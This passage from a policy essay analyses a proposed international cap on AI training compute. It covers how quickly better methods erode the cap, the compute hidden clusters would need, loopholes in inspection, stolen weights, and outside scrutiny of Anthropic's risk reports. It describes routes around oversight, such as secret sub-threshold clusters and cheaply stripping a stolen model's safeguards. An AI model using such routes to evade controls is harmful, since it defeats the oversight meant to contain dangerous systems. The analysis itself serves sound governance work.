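Slowing improvement from 3x to 1.2x a year would keep the cap effective six times as long, while making the cap ten times stricter would add only 2.1 years at the higher rate. How long the cap stays effective would therefore depend more on the research ban than on the cap's strictness. The ban's effect is also the hardest part to predict, because nobody has tried to suppress progress in a field this large and commercially valuable.

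The twentyfold rate is probably too high for a world with a cap, because followers would have no legal newer models to learn from. But one discovery could remove years of margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

The treaty's technical staff could lower the limits as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the threshold for banned training runs would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years, reaching the size of run that the draft now leaves alone. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, and inspectors would then be looking for single machines. Scher and colleagues accept that without limits on research, any tolerable system of inspection would last only a few years.

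Automated research makes this worse. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AI didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running. They warned that if that changed, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive inspections. Anthropic's filing suggests that AI is close to that capability. A ban on research by 5,000 people achieves little if existing models can look for better methods on chips that the treaty lets companies keep using.

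### Secret clusters and countries that don't sign

A government that signed the treaty could still hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues think large clusters are easy to find because of their size and power use, and that smaller ones are harder to find. The table shows what a cluster of each size could do, using their assumption that an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when training with low-precision numbers. The last column gives the time each cluster would need to repeat Grok 4's training (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP).

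| H100s in the cluster | How easily others could find it | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably find it | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 117 days | 160 years |
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years | 1,000 years |

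A thousand hidden chips could exceed the cap in less than two weeks but couldn't produce a frontier model in any useful time. The cap would therefore be hard to enforce exactly but fairly effective against large secret projects, at least at first. After 4.2 years of threefold annual improvement, the same thousand chips could match Grok 4 in about two months. If China has 2 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for all but one in every 2,000 to rule that out.

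Under the draft treaty, any country could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the treaty council's approval. But the council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The two countries most able to break the treaty could therefore each block inspections of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on each country's spies and offering asylum to whistleblowers, and a refusal would also look suspicious.

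Countries outside the treaty are a separate problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They propose that treaty members deny AI chips to countries that don't sign, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to print them. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project directly.

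The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it. India, Pakistan and Israel built them without joining the treaty, and North Korea left it. Scher and colleagues argue that even one failure would be too many with superintelligence. Almost any treaty would fall short of that standard. But if the goal is to gain time, a treaty that held back every country but one for several years would achieve much more than a lead of a few months.

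### Why a cap still needs weight security

A developer gains much less from a pause if someone can steal its model. Suppose Corvane has a tenfold lead in effective compute and stops for a year to work on safety, while a foreign rival outside any cap increases its own ninefold. Corvane is still slightly ahead after the year if the rival has stolen nothing, but if the rival steals Corvane's weights on the first day and has the chips to use them, the rival finishes nine times ahead.

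A treaty that binds both of them removes part of that danger, because the rival can't lawfully build on the model it stole. A cap can prevent new dangerous models from being trained, but it doesn't recover existing ones, so the rival and anyone else who obtains the stolen model can still use it. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. Under MIRI's draft, a thief could run a model of that size on a cluster that inspectors never visit. Removing the model's safeguards would take too little training for anyone to notice.

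Secret methods would matter even more under a cap. With compute per run fixed, better methods would be the main way to train a stronger model, so they would be very valuable to anyone willing to cheat. If Corvane knows a method that achieves the same result with a tenth of the compute, a leak would eliminate 2.1 of the 4.2 years in the earlier example. The draft's research ban would require governments to keep such findings secret, much as the United States does with nuclear weapon designs.

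A cap also makes security easier in one way, because developers don't train the more capable models that could be stolen. Lifland and colleagues point out that even a purely domestic US limit would slow China, which would have less capable American models to distil and worse methods and models to steal. This counts against the idea that a country that slows down alone simply gives away its lead. The effect weakens as the follower gets closer, because it has less left to copy.

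Inspections, however, could increase the risk of theft. MIRI's draft treaty would let American and Chinese inspectors see the code and data for every training run above 10²² FLOP. The treaty's staff could also ask for copies of the model, and would have to pass everything they received to both governments. A run that small contains few secrets worth stealing, especially if it may use only approved methods. But inspectors would also have physical access to the large data centres that run existing frontier models, where a spy on the inspection team could do far more harm. The draft allows for less access at sensitive sites, which would reduce that risk but make cheating harder to detect.

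*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes controlling chips and securing weights, but not capping training. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, and to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A group needs both chips and weights to run a model, so each measure still helps if the other fails.

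"Superintelligence Strategy" relies on deterrence to restrain a powerful state. It predicts that if one country came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This deterrence might slow a reckless project without any treaty. But rivals must be able to detect the project and reach it, and SL5 security, which is meant to keep out the most capable states, would make both harder. A country that could stop every foreign spy would have less to fear from sabotage and less reason to slow down.

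### Secrecy and outside checks

People outside a company also need information to judge whether it is handling a dangerous model responsibly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on the points where a second opinion would have helped most.

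Publishing the evidence might have shortened Anthropic's lead, but withholding it to protect algorithmic secrets made it harder for the public to check how the company was using that lead. Private access for evaluators is a reasonable compromise, since it let at least one outside group see the material. It works less well if the company chooses the evaluators. Anthropic selects the reviewers for its risk reports, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve its choices.

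Secrecy has also increased inside Anthropic. Until July 2026, the company promised to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with a few redactions. The company was growing quickly, and restricting the full reports reduces the number of people a spy could recruit, but it also reduces the number who could notice a serious mistake and object.

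Amodei hopes that embedded evaluators can solve part of this problem. They would have access similar to an employee's, check training as well as finished models, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and plans to publish a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could fund them and protect their independence. Their access would make each evaluator a target for foreign intelligence services. In June, Anthropic asked for evaluators' security to match their access. A small non-profit might not be able to afford security at SL4 or above without government help.
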